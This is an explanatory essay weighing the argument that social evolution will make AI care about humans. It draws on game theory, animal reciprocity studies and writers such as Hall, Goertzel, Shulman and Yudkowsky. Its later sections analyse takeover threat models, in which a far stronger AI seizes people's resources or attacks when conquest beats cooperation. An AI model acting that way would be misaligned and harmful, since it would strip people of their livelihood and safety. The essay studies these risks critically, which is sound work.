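# The evolution of cooperation and empathy as an argument that AI will care about people

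## What is the argument from social animals?

Some critics argue that many warnings about advanced AI leave out how social life shapes minds. Animals that live in groups learn to cooperate, they say, and animals that cooperate for long enough come to care what happens to one another. An AI that develops among other agents should therefore learn to cooperate with them and come to care about them too. The warnings these critics are answering assume that a machine could become far more capable than people without caring about them at all, and might then pursue its own goal and treat people as obstacles or ignore them.

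The strongest version of the argument doesn't depend on anything special about humans. An animal that meets the same companions every day usually does better by returning favours than by cheating. But tracking favours takes a lot of mental effort, and an animal that returns them only after calculating the benefit will make mistakes and lose friends. An animal that likes its companions and wants them to do well gets the same benefits with less effort, so evolution produced animals that like their companions. Monkeys and apes seem to resent unequal rewards, and many social animals seem to comfort a companion that has lost a fight. If distantly related animals evolved this kind of caring independently, then it looks like a general effect of social life, and AI systems, which already interact with people and each other all day, should come to care too.

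Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Repeated interaction rewards cooperation.
2. Selection for cooperation tends to produce caring as well as cooperative behaviour.
3. This happened independently in many lineages.
4. Relevantly similar interaction will shape AI systems.
5. The care that results will extend to humans, and it will last.

Game theorists can test the claim about repeated interaction, and biologists can test the two claims about animals. The other claims are forecasts about how people will build AI and what will happen once the builders are no longer the stronger party.

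The argument from social animals is stronger if care evolved independently in several lineages. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits convergent evolution, and they use homology for a trait that species share because a common ancestor had it. If elephants, crows and apes each came to care on their own, they are three independent cases of the same result. If they all inherited the beginnings of care from one ancestor, they count as only one case, which supports hardly any prediction about a machine that descends from none of them.

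The argument is more fragile than it sounds because all five premises have to be true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). Even if a premise is false, an AI might still come to care about people in some other way.

### Cooperation, caring, empathy and sympathy

Much of the difficulty lies in the step from cooperating to caring, which everyday language often treats as the same thing. Suppose an old man who lives alone has broken his hip.

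Cooperation is behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever the motive. A trader who delivers a man's groceries every week at fair prices is cooperating, even though he does it to keep the customer. Empathy means sharing or representing what another feels, and it need not lead to help. A con artist who telephones the same man and hears how lonely he is can use that understanding to keep him talking until he reads out his card number.

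Sympathy is being moved by another's feelings to want things to go well for them. The nurse feels it when she sees the man's fear before his operation. At the end of a double shift, she also checks on him while he is asleep, though she is too tired to feel much and he will never know she came. This is caring, which means wanting another's good for its own sake, so someone who cares keeps helping even when they can get nothing in return.

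The trader and the nurse may look alike to an observer for months, until the man's money runs out and the trader stops helping while the nurse continues. So the question to ask about any finding of helpful behaviour, in a chimpanzee or a machine, is whether the help continues when the helper cannot gain from it. Gain here includes a good reputation, a favour next year and the avoidance of punishment. It also includes anything the helper expects to gain, even mistakenly. A nurse who believes her supervisor is behind the curtain has not yet been tested, even if the supervisor went home hours ago.

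Joshua Fox made a similar distinction for machines in a talk on why superintelligence does not imply benevolence. According to *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010), Fox separated "instrumental" benevolence from "axiomatic" benevolence. Instrumental benevolence comes from other agents' capacity to monitor, punish and reward. People may have no such capacity over a superintelligence, and Fox thought that nothing guaranteed axiomatic benevolence either, since neither simple nor complex goals have to include the good of others. Other writers on AI risk also replied that animals and machines acquire their motives differently.

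### Orthogonality and the accident of ancestry

The argument from social animals answers two ideas. The first is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine could be devoted to making paperclips. The second is that human kindness is an accident of ancestry, which a mind with a different past would have no reason to share. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frames the second issue as a question: is human morality "a quirk of primate evolution", or are there universal moral values?

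The argument can do little against the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible. Even a thousand kind species would not show that an unkind mind is impossible. But the argument can challenge the further inference that because such a mind could exist, we should expect one, and most of the worry depends on that inference.

The ancestry idea draws on a well-known picture by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) drew all human minds as a tiny dot inside a vast space of possible minds. He also argued that any claim that all minds specifiable in a trillion bits or fewer behave in a certain way has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false.

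A reader pointed out under the post that the arithmetic proves less than it seems to. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computation can determine, for every possible computer program, whether the program will ever stop. This limit applies to every mind in that space, even though a claim about so many minds has an enormous number of chances to be false. The number of possible designs therefore cannot rule out a law that applies to all of them. Yudkowsky would not have objected to looking for such laws, since he urges readers in the post to ask what a particular makeup causes a mind to do, and why.

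Advocates of the social argument think the mathematics of repeated interactions provides something like a law. If they are right, the law applies only to minds that have such interactions. It doesn't cover a mind that someone designs and runs in isolation, so the argument's relevance to AI depends heavily on how AI systems are created.

### Early advocates

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall set out a version of the argument in *Ethics for Machines* (2000). He wrote that human moral codes, like the grammars of languages, vary within limits that the brain imposes. He explained this moral instinct by the situations that social animals often face. Many are forms of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating although both do worse if both cheat. Hall argued that a rule that made people act against their apparent interest could help a whole group prosper, and genes for obeying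 such rules would then spread. He credited dogs with a sense of right and wrong and guessed that the higher mammals, especially social primates, have the rudiments of morality. He also wrote that "it seems likely that ultimately robots with consciences would appear and thrive."

The word "ultimately" matters in that sentence, because Hall expected AIs left to themselves to develop consciences only after many societies of AIs had risen, wasted their strength on fighting each other, and died out. "Personally I don't want to wait," he wrote, and he urged engineers to build consciences in from the start. A website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, carries an address to future AIs that makes the same prediction ("In the long run, you would evolve morality as well") and expresses the hope that they will learn from the human example and avoid the carnage.

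The moral instinct that Hall derived from evolution is also narrower than care. It is a disposition to learn rules and stick to them, and he thought evolution might well have favoured killing those who broke them. A creature with this instinct could keep all its promises without caring about anyone it made them to.

Hall returned to the subject in "The Age of Virtuous Machines", the twentieth chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007). The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other, and programs that began by cooperating did well. Hall saw this as a path to moral machines: "In a world of autonomous agents who can recognize each other, cooperators can prosper". AIs might even have advantages over people, because they could keep track of far more partners and, since they need not die, could not count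 on death to let them escape the consequences of a fraud.

Hall added an argument from trade. Suppose that you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you swap twelve of your widgets for all of his doohickeys. You now have 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. So a far more productive AI could still profit from dealing with people. But the half hour you save each day by trading with Joe gives you no reason to visit him once he is too ill to make doohickeys. Hall himself warned that differences in ability might be much greater among AIs than among humans, which "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism."

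Later advocates adopted the term "attractor", which in mathematics means a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from anywhere nearby, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), Mark Waser proposed a foundation for ethics that would be an attractor for intelligent behaviour in general, and offered it as a way to make AI safe. He also appealed to the historical record, writing in *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a post on LessWrong, that "evolution and history say that cooperation and ethics are stable attractors". Yet the agent in that post resolves to be ethical "in order to obtain assistance, prevent interference", and to reach its own goals more effectively. An agent could make that resolution purely out of self-interest, without caring about people.

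The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, used a more demanding definition of ethics. Under it, an agent has an ethics only if it could do without one, believes that its actions benefit others, and can tell that it would not take those actions without the ethics. This excludes a trader who would deliver the groceries even without an ethics. Goertzel found it plausible that ethics in this sense is an attractor, which means only that a society that *almost* has ethics will eventually get it. Other attractors with quite different properties may exist, and a society that starts near one of those may settle there instead.

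Goertzel also limited the claim to agents of roughly equal ability. If one group were much stronger than another, he thought it easier to argue that members of each group would treat one another decently and that the strong would exploit the weak. Waser replied in the comments that slavery had ended because it was less profitable than cooperation. Goertzel answered that slaves had never really been less able than their owners, so the example did not apply to his argument.

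Others were discussing this theme in those years. *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2009) discussed biologists' and economists' growing interest in cooperation alongside competition. Steve Omohundro was not an optimist by temperament and is better known for arguing that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

A shorter statement of the argument comes from Will Newsome, who worked at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. Newsome commented that rereading Yudkowsky's post on the space of minds annoyed him because it ignored the ways in which increasingly intelligent minds might converge. When pressed for reasons, he offered what he called a sleep-deprived sketch, in which "iterated games for social animals will probably yield cooperation and possibly altruism." Newsome was more candid than most advocates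 in treating altruism as less likely than cooperation, since an agent can cooperate for its own gain without caring about others. Another commenter in the thread rejected the argument, writing, "Human values are contingent on our entire evolutionary history."

### Cooperation as an attractor, 2025 and 2026

*Ethical Attractors*, a 2025 conference abstract, expresses the attractor idea mathematically. Agents on a network play a game with the score Ψ = Φ + κH, where Φ tracks the group's welfare, H measures its diversity, and κ sets how much diversity counts. Under one simple rule, agents tend to copy what most of their neighbours do. Under the other, Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of the rewards each move has brought and comes to prefer the moves with the highest rewards. Both rules raise Ψ, and the hope is that cooperation can sustain itself this way without constant policing. That hope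 is reasonable for open-source projects and climate agreements, the cases the abstract mentions, but it has little to do with caring, because an agent that consists of a table of rewards can cooperate very reliably without wanting anyone's good.

The fullest recent restatement of the argument is a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.) Its author claims no academic credentials and developed the text in a long collaboration with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The essay's central claim is that "cooperation is a convergent attractor in complex adaptive systems." The author grants that the orthogonality thesis is logically possible but rejects it as a prediction about AI that descends from large language models. These are the systems behind today's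 chatbots, and they learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing.

The essayist cites as evidence the biologist Michael Levin's work on how cells act together in a body. On this view, a cancer cell has lost its connection to the rest of the body and gone back to looking after itself, and a paperclip-making superintelligence would be a similar, rare breakdown in a world where cooperation is normal. But the cells of a body descend from a single fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, so a cell that dies for the body is helping its close kin. People and AI systems have no such kinship, which weakens the comparison.

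The author also argues that a system able to foresee all the consequences of its actions would cooperate out of good sense: "Defection is a strategy that works only under conditions of limited modelling capacity." This is false as a general claim. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, defecting gives a player a better result whatever the other player does, and a player who foresees everything will foresee that too. Even where the claim holds, it describes an AI that helps because helping benefits the AI.

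Another argument in the same essay does try to show that AI will care about people. The author holds that a model trained on human writing learns the deep structure of human values along with the facts, and that no known training process would remove the values and leave the abilities. This argument may be more promising, but it is not an argument from social animals, since a model could learn from human writing without ever dealing with another agent. It is closer to the work of writers on value formation who in 2022 and 2023 looked to human upbringing instead of evolution, and to the hopes of the AI pioneers Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton for machines that care about people.

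The essay opens with three findings that would change the author's mind: a language model that develops truly alien goals despite its human training text, an account of how training could erase deep values while leaving surface abilities intact, and an experiment in which artificial agents defect more, among other agents, as they become more intelligent. The experiment is worth running, but the opposite result would be less reassuring than the author supposes. More intelligent agents could defect less out of self-interest, just as a trader cheats his customers less when he learns that cheating is bad for business.

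## When does repeated dealing make selfish agents cooperate?

The grocery trader deals fairly this week because he hopes for another order next week. How likely does that order have to be? Game theorists can answer with a number, and their usual tool is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that most researchers use, you would score as follows:

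| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns you more whatever the other player does: 5 points instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The other player has the same payoffs, so two players who want only points for themselves both defect and score 1 each, though they could have had 3 each. Taking turns exploiting each other would average only 2.5 points each per round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating.

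Selfish players who reason perfectly will cooperate in a repeated game only if it has no known last round. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Neither has a reason to cooperate in round ten, because there is no later round in which the other could return the favour. Cooperating in round nine can't earn anything either, since both will defect in round ten anyway, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Real populations are less uniform, and Leimar and McNamara (2023) note in *Game theory in biology* that cooperation can evolve even over a fixed number of rounds if the players' strategies vary enough.

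### How much future is enough

Let δ (delta) be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that the two players meet for another. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect once, and from then on defects forever. If you always cooperate, you expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1−δ). If you defect now, you get 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

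3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5−3)/(5−1) = 1/2. This requires only a short expected future, since a game with an even chance of stopping after each round lasts two rounds on average.

The strategy Tit for Tat punishes defection less harshly than a strategy that never forgives. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous one. But milder punishment deters cheating less. You can defect now for 5 points, cooperate next round while your partner defects, which earns you 0, and then return to mutual cooperation. Steady cooperation would have earned 3 + 3δ over those two rounds, so defecting gains you nothing only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means that δ must be at least 2/3.

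Between the two thresholds, a selfish agent can gain by cheating Tit for Tat but not by cheating a partner who retaliates forever. If δ is 0.6, steady cooperation yields 7.5 points, cheating Tit for Tat once yields 7.7, and cheating the partner who retaliates forever yields 6.5.

### Axelrod's tournaments

A player can use these thresholds to decide whether a given partner is worth cooperating with, but not how to play against a stranger whose strategy could be anything. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, whose results later encouraged Hall to hope for moral machines, invited researchers to submit computer programs for this problem. Each of the fourteen entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points a game. Two players who always cooperate would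 score 600 each.

Axelrod then published an analysis and invited new entries, this time from the general public as well. The second tournament had 63 programs, and Tit for Tat won again. Axelrod didn't tell entrants how long the games would be. He drew the lengths in advance from a distribution in which each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so the probability of continuing was above 99.6%, far higher than the two-thirds that Tit for Tat needs. The tournaments therefore showed which strategies do well in long interactions, but they provide little evidence about short ones.

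Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a game, because it defects only after the other player has defected. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full score table of the first tournament, which shows Tit for Tat losing to the program Joss by 225 points to 230. Tit for Tat won overall because it scored about 600 points in many of its games, while more aggressive programs lowered one another's scores.

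Tit for Tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments depended partly on the other entries and on the format. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the original Fortran programs and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. When they added other strategies, they found that the original field had been especially favourable to Tit for Tat. Rapoport and his co-authors changed the format of the first tournament by dividing its entries into three groups, with a final for the group winners. Across all 756,756 possible divisions, Tit for Tat won only 11% of the tournaments, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%.

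The advantage of never defecting first held up much better. Eight of the fifteen programs in the first tournament followed this rule, which Axelrod called being "nice", and between them they won 99.7% of the reorganised tournaments. The case for being nice is therefore stronger than the case for Tit for Tat in particular, but it also comes from a field in which about half the programs were already nice.

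Tit for Tat also handles mistakes badly. If two copies are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they keep alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0 until another mistake restores cooperation or makes things worse. A more forgiving version sometimes cooperates even after the other player has defected. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026), such strategies are more stable than strict Tit for Tat when players make mistakes, because forgiveness stops the cycle of retaliation.

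### Reciprocal altruism and the other routes

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that natural selection could favour making a sacrifice to help an unrelated individual, provided the help tended to be returned later. He called this reciprocal altruism. A grouper lets a small wrasse clean parasites off it and then doesn't eat the wrasse, because it may need the wrasse to clean it again. A bird that gives a warning call takes a risk, but it may benefit later if the hawk catches nothing and stops hunting in the area. His third example was humans, and he discussed at length the emotions that might support their exchanges.

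Leimar and McNamara point out that neither animal example is strict reciprocity, in which each party could gain immediately by cheating but refrains because its partner would then stop helping. The calling bird benefits from driving off the hawk even if no other bird calls in return. Leimar and McNamara reach the "somewhat surprising conclusion" that Trivers did not claim strict reciprocity was important in any species except ours.

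William Hamilton showed in the 1960s that a gene for helping can also spread if the helper's relatives benefit, because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads when r > c/b, where c is the helper's loss, b is the recipient's gain and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full brothers and 1/8 for cousins. J. B. S. Haldane had joked earlier that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

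In 2006 the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak grouped Hamilton's rule with four similarly simple rules. The last column of the table applies each rule to an act that lowers the helper's reproductive success by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 5.

| Route | Why helping spreads | Rule | If c = 1 and b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatives share the helper's genes | r > c/b | Brothers qualify and cousins do not |
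| Direct reciprocity | The recipient may return the help | δ > c/b | The chance of meeting again must exceed 20% |
| Indirect reciprocity | Third parties reward a good reputation | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | That chance must exceed 20% |
| Network reciprocity | Helpers cluster and help one another | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than five neighbours each |
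| Group selection | Groups of helpers grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | With groups of up to 20, more than five groups |

The rule for direct reciprocity is the earlier calculation applied to a simpler game, in which a player who helps gives up the same amount whatever the other player does. Permanent retaliation and Tit for Tat therefore have the same threshold. The rule only gives the condition under which a population of Tit for Tat players can keep out players who always defect. Even when that condition is met, a single Tit for Tat player in a population of defectors does worse than they do, because it helps each of them on the first move and gets nothing back, so cooperation also needs some way to get started.

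An AI has no human relatives, so direct and indirect reciprocity seem the most relevant routes to cooperation. Both depend on a cheat having something to lose, and an agent much more powerful than its partners could have little to lose.

### The folk theorem and the unfair bargain

A long future can also make bad arrangements stable. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it was widely known among them in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Roughly, if the players are likely enough to meet again, almost any pattern of average scores can be sustained in equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The scores must be achievable, and each player must average more than the minimum they could guarantee themselves whatever the other does. In our game that minimum is 1, which anyone can get by always defecting.

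Suppose Ann and Ben both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Ann defects while Ben cooperates. Ann averages 4 points a round and Ben averages 1.5. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever and get 1 point each per round. Once the continuation probability reaches about 85%, Ben does better to keep to the pattern. At 60% he would break it, though the same threat could still sustain cooperation by both players in every round. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every continuation probability. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but doesn't determine whether it will happen or who will get most of the benefit.

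Ann doesn't even need a shared understanding with Ben. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unfair division alone, by reacting to nothing but the previous round. They called the strategies extortionate. With an extortion factor of 3, whatever Ben does, Ann's average score above 1 will be three times his:

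Ann's score − 1 = 3 × (Ben's score − 1).

She can do this by cooperating with probability 11/13 after a round in which both cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only Ben did, and 0 if neither did. Ben can then raise his own score only by raising hers three times as much. If he simply adjusts his play to earn more, he ends up cooperating every time, earning about 1.91 points a round to her 3.73. Remembering more rounds won't help him. He can refuse to cooperate, at a cost to himself, and hope that she lowers her demand, but if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, his refusal achieves nothing. Tit for Tat belongs to the same mathematical family, with a factor of 1, which is why it divides points evenly.

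Extortioners do badly against each other. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, the only solution is no surplus, and both score 1. In an evolving population, a successful strategy becomes common and soon has to play against copies of itself. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, studied the opposite type, generous strategies, which ensure that either both players get the full reward for cooperating or the generous one gets less than the other. They found that selection replaces extortioners with generous players, who then resist being replaced by extortioners.

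This is the theory's best support for the hope that cooperation wins in the long run, but it may depend on everyone belonging to one population. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also finds that extortion can help cooperation get started but cannot be the outcome of evolution, except between a host species and the organisms that live inside it. Hosts can extort from these organisms because they play the game against them and not against other hosts, so they avoid the poor results that extortioners get against each other. People and AI systems would also be two separate populations.

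In experiments with people, extortion has sometimes earned less than generosity and sometimes more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortioner or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every person they faced but earned less than the generous partners, because people held back their cooperation even though they lost points by doing so. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), however, extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long and the volunteers knew they were playing a computer. Perhaps people see little point in punishing a program that cannot learn from it. If so, the human habit of punishing unfairness may protect us less well against machines than against other people.

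### How common is reciprocity in nature?

The best-known animal example is the common vampire bat, which lives entirely on blood and can starve if its hunting fails. A bat that has fed will bring up some of its meal for a hungry companion. *Reciprocity*, a 2019 review, describes field observations in which bats that gave more help to a partner also received more from it. To test this pattern in captivity, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson took a bat out of its colony, let it go hungry for a day, put it back and recorded who fed it. Help received in the past predicted donations better than kinship did. *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* (Ripperger and Carter, 2021) adds that females often feed unrelated bats they have bonded with, and that these bonds develop from roosting together and grooming.

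*Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse* (2023) proposes that reindeer also reciprocate, by nursing the calves of mothers who have nursed theirs. Unrelated Norway rats share food reciprocally too, but *The smell of hunger* (2020) found that they adjust their help to how hungry the partner smells, whereas a strict Tit for Tat player would respond only to what the partner did last time.

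In a 2009 review of cooperation between unrelated animals, the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity is rare and that most supposed cases probably have simpler explanations. Sometimes both animals gain immediately, so neither is tempted to cheat, and sometimes one forces the other to help. Leimar and McNamara lean towards the same view. They accept that some form of reciprocity may contribute to food sharing in vampire bats, but add that the bats also favour relatives and choose their partners, and that their network of relationships doesn't look much like a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

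Laboratory games support the doubters. Blue jays did not learn to cooperate when researchers rewarded them according to the prisoner's dilemma, but they did learn to when cooperating brought a larger reward whatever the other bird did. Rats in such games have mostly ended up not cooperating. In one study, rats cooperated with each other in nearly half the rounds, but the sequence of their choices did not match Tit for Tat.

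Animals cooperate a great deal, but the reciprocity in Axelrod's tournaments probably explains only a small part of this cooperation. Kinship and immediate mutual benefit may explain most of it, and advocates of the social argument who move straight from Tit for Tat to kindness in animals overlook both.

### Behaviour without motive

In the code that Knight and colleagues print, Tit for Tat is essentially a single line, and nothing in it represents concern for the other player. The payoff table leaves out such concern too. A game theorist's points are supposed to cover everything that matters to a player, so if Ben starts to care about Ann, his payoffs change. Suppose he values each of her points at three-quarters of one of his own. If Ann cooperates, he now gets 5.25 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 3.75 by cooperating and 1.75 by defecting. He will cooperate even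 if they play only once, and he is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. A theorem about selfish players in that dilemma therefore assumes that neither cares very much about the other, so it can't be evidence that they will come to care.

In biologists' models, by contrast, the points count offspring, not what the animal wants. A bat that carefully tracks which roostmates have repaid it and a bat that is simply fond of its roostmates could share blood with the same partners on the same nights and have the same number of young, so the models would predict both equally well.

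## Does reciprocity survive a large gap in power?

The calculations so far assume that a cheated partner can retaliate. If you cheat, your score drops from 3 points a round to 1, because the other player stops cooperating and you have nobody else to play with. But suppose the grocery trader could take over the old man's house, and no court or neighbour would stop him. He would lose a customer and gain a house to let. If he doesn't care about the man, his decision depends on whether the rent would exceed the profit on the groceries.

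Many critics of the argument from social animals reply with cases where one side has far more power than the other. Reciprocity restrains an agent only if the other side can reward or hurt it, and people may one day be unable to do either to an AI. The two sides don't have to be equally strong, but each must be able to reward or hurt the other enough to affect its choices.

The earlier formula needs only a small change to cover unequal partners. Let the stronger side earn R in every round in which it cooperates. It can instead seize what the weaker side has, which earns it G once and V in every later round. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1−δ) and seizing is worth G + δV/(1−δ). As long as G is larger than V, cooperating is at least as good when

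δ ≥ (G − R)/(G − V).

With R = 3 and G = 5, the result depends heavily on V:

| V, the stronger side's score per round after seizing | Continuation probability needed | Average length of such a game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 rounds |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 rounds |
| 2.99 | 0.995 | 201 rounds |
| More than 3 | None is high enough | – |

V is how well the strong side does without the weak one. It includes the rent from the house, the harvest from any land the strong side has taken, and the work of whoever or whatever replaces the weak side. Continuing resistance and punishment by third parties lower V. Whatever the strong side spends or loses in the fight itself lowers G.

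Once V is larger than R, a longer future gives the stronger side more reason to seize. If V is 3.5, seizing beats cooperating by 2.5 points when δ is 0.5 and by 6.5 points when δ is 0.9, because the stronger side expects to receive the higher income for longer. Some advocates of the social argument overlooked this in the early years of LessWrong when they argued that an intelligent AI would be patient, and so would not give up an endless series of profitable exchanges with people for a short-term gain. Other users asked why the AI would want people for those exchanges if it could replace them with something more efficient.

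### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among people, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would require us "to give gentle usage to these creatures", but justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and connects it with rough equality of power as a condition for justice. *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes the creatures' position in social-sounding terms, such as command, obedience and tenure, but denies that we would form a society with them. Only rough equals form a society, since their interests help to determine the rules.

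Hume used "humanity" to mean something like kindness, so the weak in his story depend entirely on whether the strong care about them. His own historical example is discouraging, since he wrote that Europeans, tempted by their great superiority over Native Americans, had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in dealing with them.

David Gauthier built a moral theory on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He started with people who pursue only their own aims and asked which restraints they would all accept because each would gain. He argued that such people have reason to become "constrained maximizers", who keep their bargains with others of the same kind even when they could gain by cheating. People can often tell who is trustworthy, so a constrained maximizer gets offers that a cheat does not. An AI that was a constrained maximizer would be better for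 us than one that recalculates before every exchange whether to betray us. But an AI would have this reason to become trustworthy only if our offers were worth having. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind, and by the same reasoning an AI could leave out everyone who had nothing to offer it.

Martha Nussbaum treated that exclusion as a reason to reject the whole approach. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argued that people with severe disabilities and animals have claims of justice because of their dignity and what they need to live well, whether or not anyone benefits from dealing with them. She also argued that people can cooperate out of compassion and a love of justice, not only for advantage. She may well be right about what the strong owe the weak, but her answer protects the weak only if the strong already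 have such motives, and it is disputed whether an AI would have them.

### Comparative advantage

Carl Shulman (2010) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Omohundro expected advanced AIs to have a drive to acquire resources, which could bring them into conflict with people. Shulman considered AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such an AI has to compare what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from attacking, including the chance of failure. Suppose it values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and peace at 60. It gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If people can offer it a peace it values at 95, that chance has to be above 95%. Shulman therefore suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the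 gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from conquest. These measures would do little to restrain an AI that was certain to win and always wanted more.

People who hope for peaceful trade with a much stronger AI often rely on comparative advantage, the principle behind Hall's widgets and doohickeys. Economists trace it to David Ricardo in the nineteenth century. Yudkowsky accepts the principle but denies that it protects the weaker party. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* describes two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make them and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

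So Freedonia saves one hour per batch by trading with Sylvania. But if it could save two hours per batch by taking Sylvania's land and farming it, Freedonia would do better without the Sylvanians. Ricardo compared trading with not trading, and assumed that both countries would still exist either way. Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's principle didn't stop people from sending horses to glue factories after cars arrived. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was not always worth the hay it ate. The principle also didn't guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

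Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI collecting the rest would lose very little by leaving us our share. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to pay. To earn their sunlight by trade, people would have to use it to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could, so in terms of the formula, he expects V to exceed R.

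A January 2026 post on LessWrong, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, supports this expectation with historical analogies. According to the post, a much smarter and better organised newcomer typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and the weaker party often loses all influence over the future. Switzerland is one exception. It survived for centuries beside much stronger neighbours, partly because its mountains made invasion difficult and partly because those neighbours were watching one another. Conquest therefore had a low G and a low V, even though the Swiss were weaker. The best answers to the parity argument are attempts to find something that would keep G and V low in the case of people too, or that would keep R high.

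### Would an AI want to trade with us?

People who doubt that a powerful AI would bargain with us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants have plenty to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks in walls or agree to stay out of our kitchens. She estimates that a colony of a million ants, paid about $5 a day in food, could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, but an AI could tell us both.

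Grace shows that a weak creature can still be useful, and that a stronger one can't take everything it has to offer by force. This would protect people only if they kept providing something that an AI couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. She concedes that we will at some point be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us. Communication isn't enough either, since people communicate fairly well with dogs and horses but own them instead of hiring them.

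Grace adds that even a creature without skills can offer to move out of the way, which saves the stronger side the trouble of killing it. That may be true if the creature has somewhere to go, but the deal resembles the one Ann imposed on Ben in the extortion game, where the weaker player gains from agreeing only because refusing would be worse.

### Legal rights for AIs

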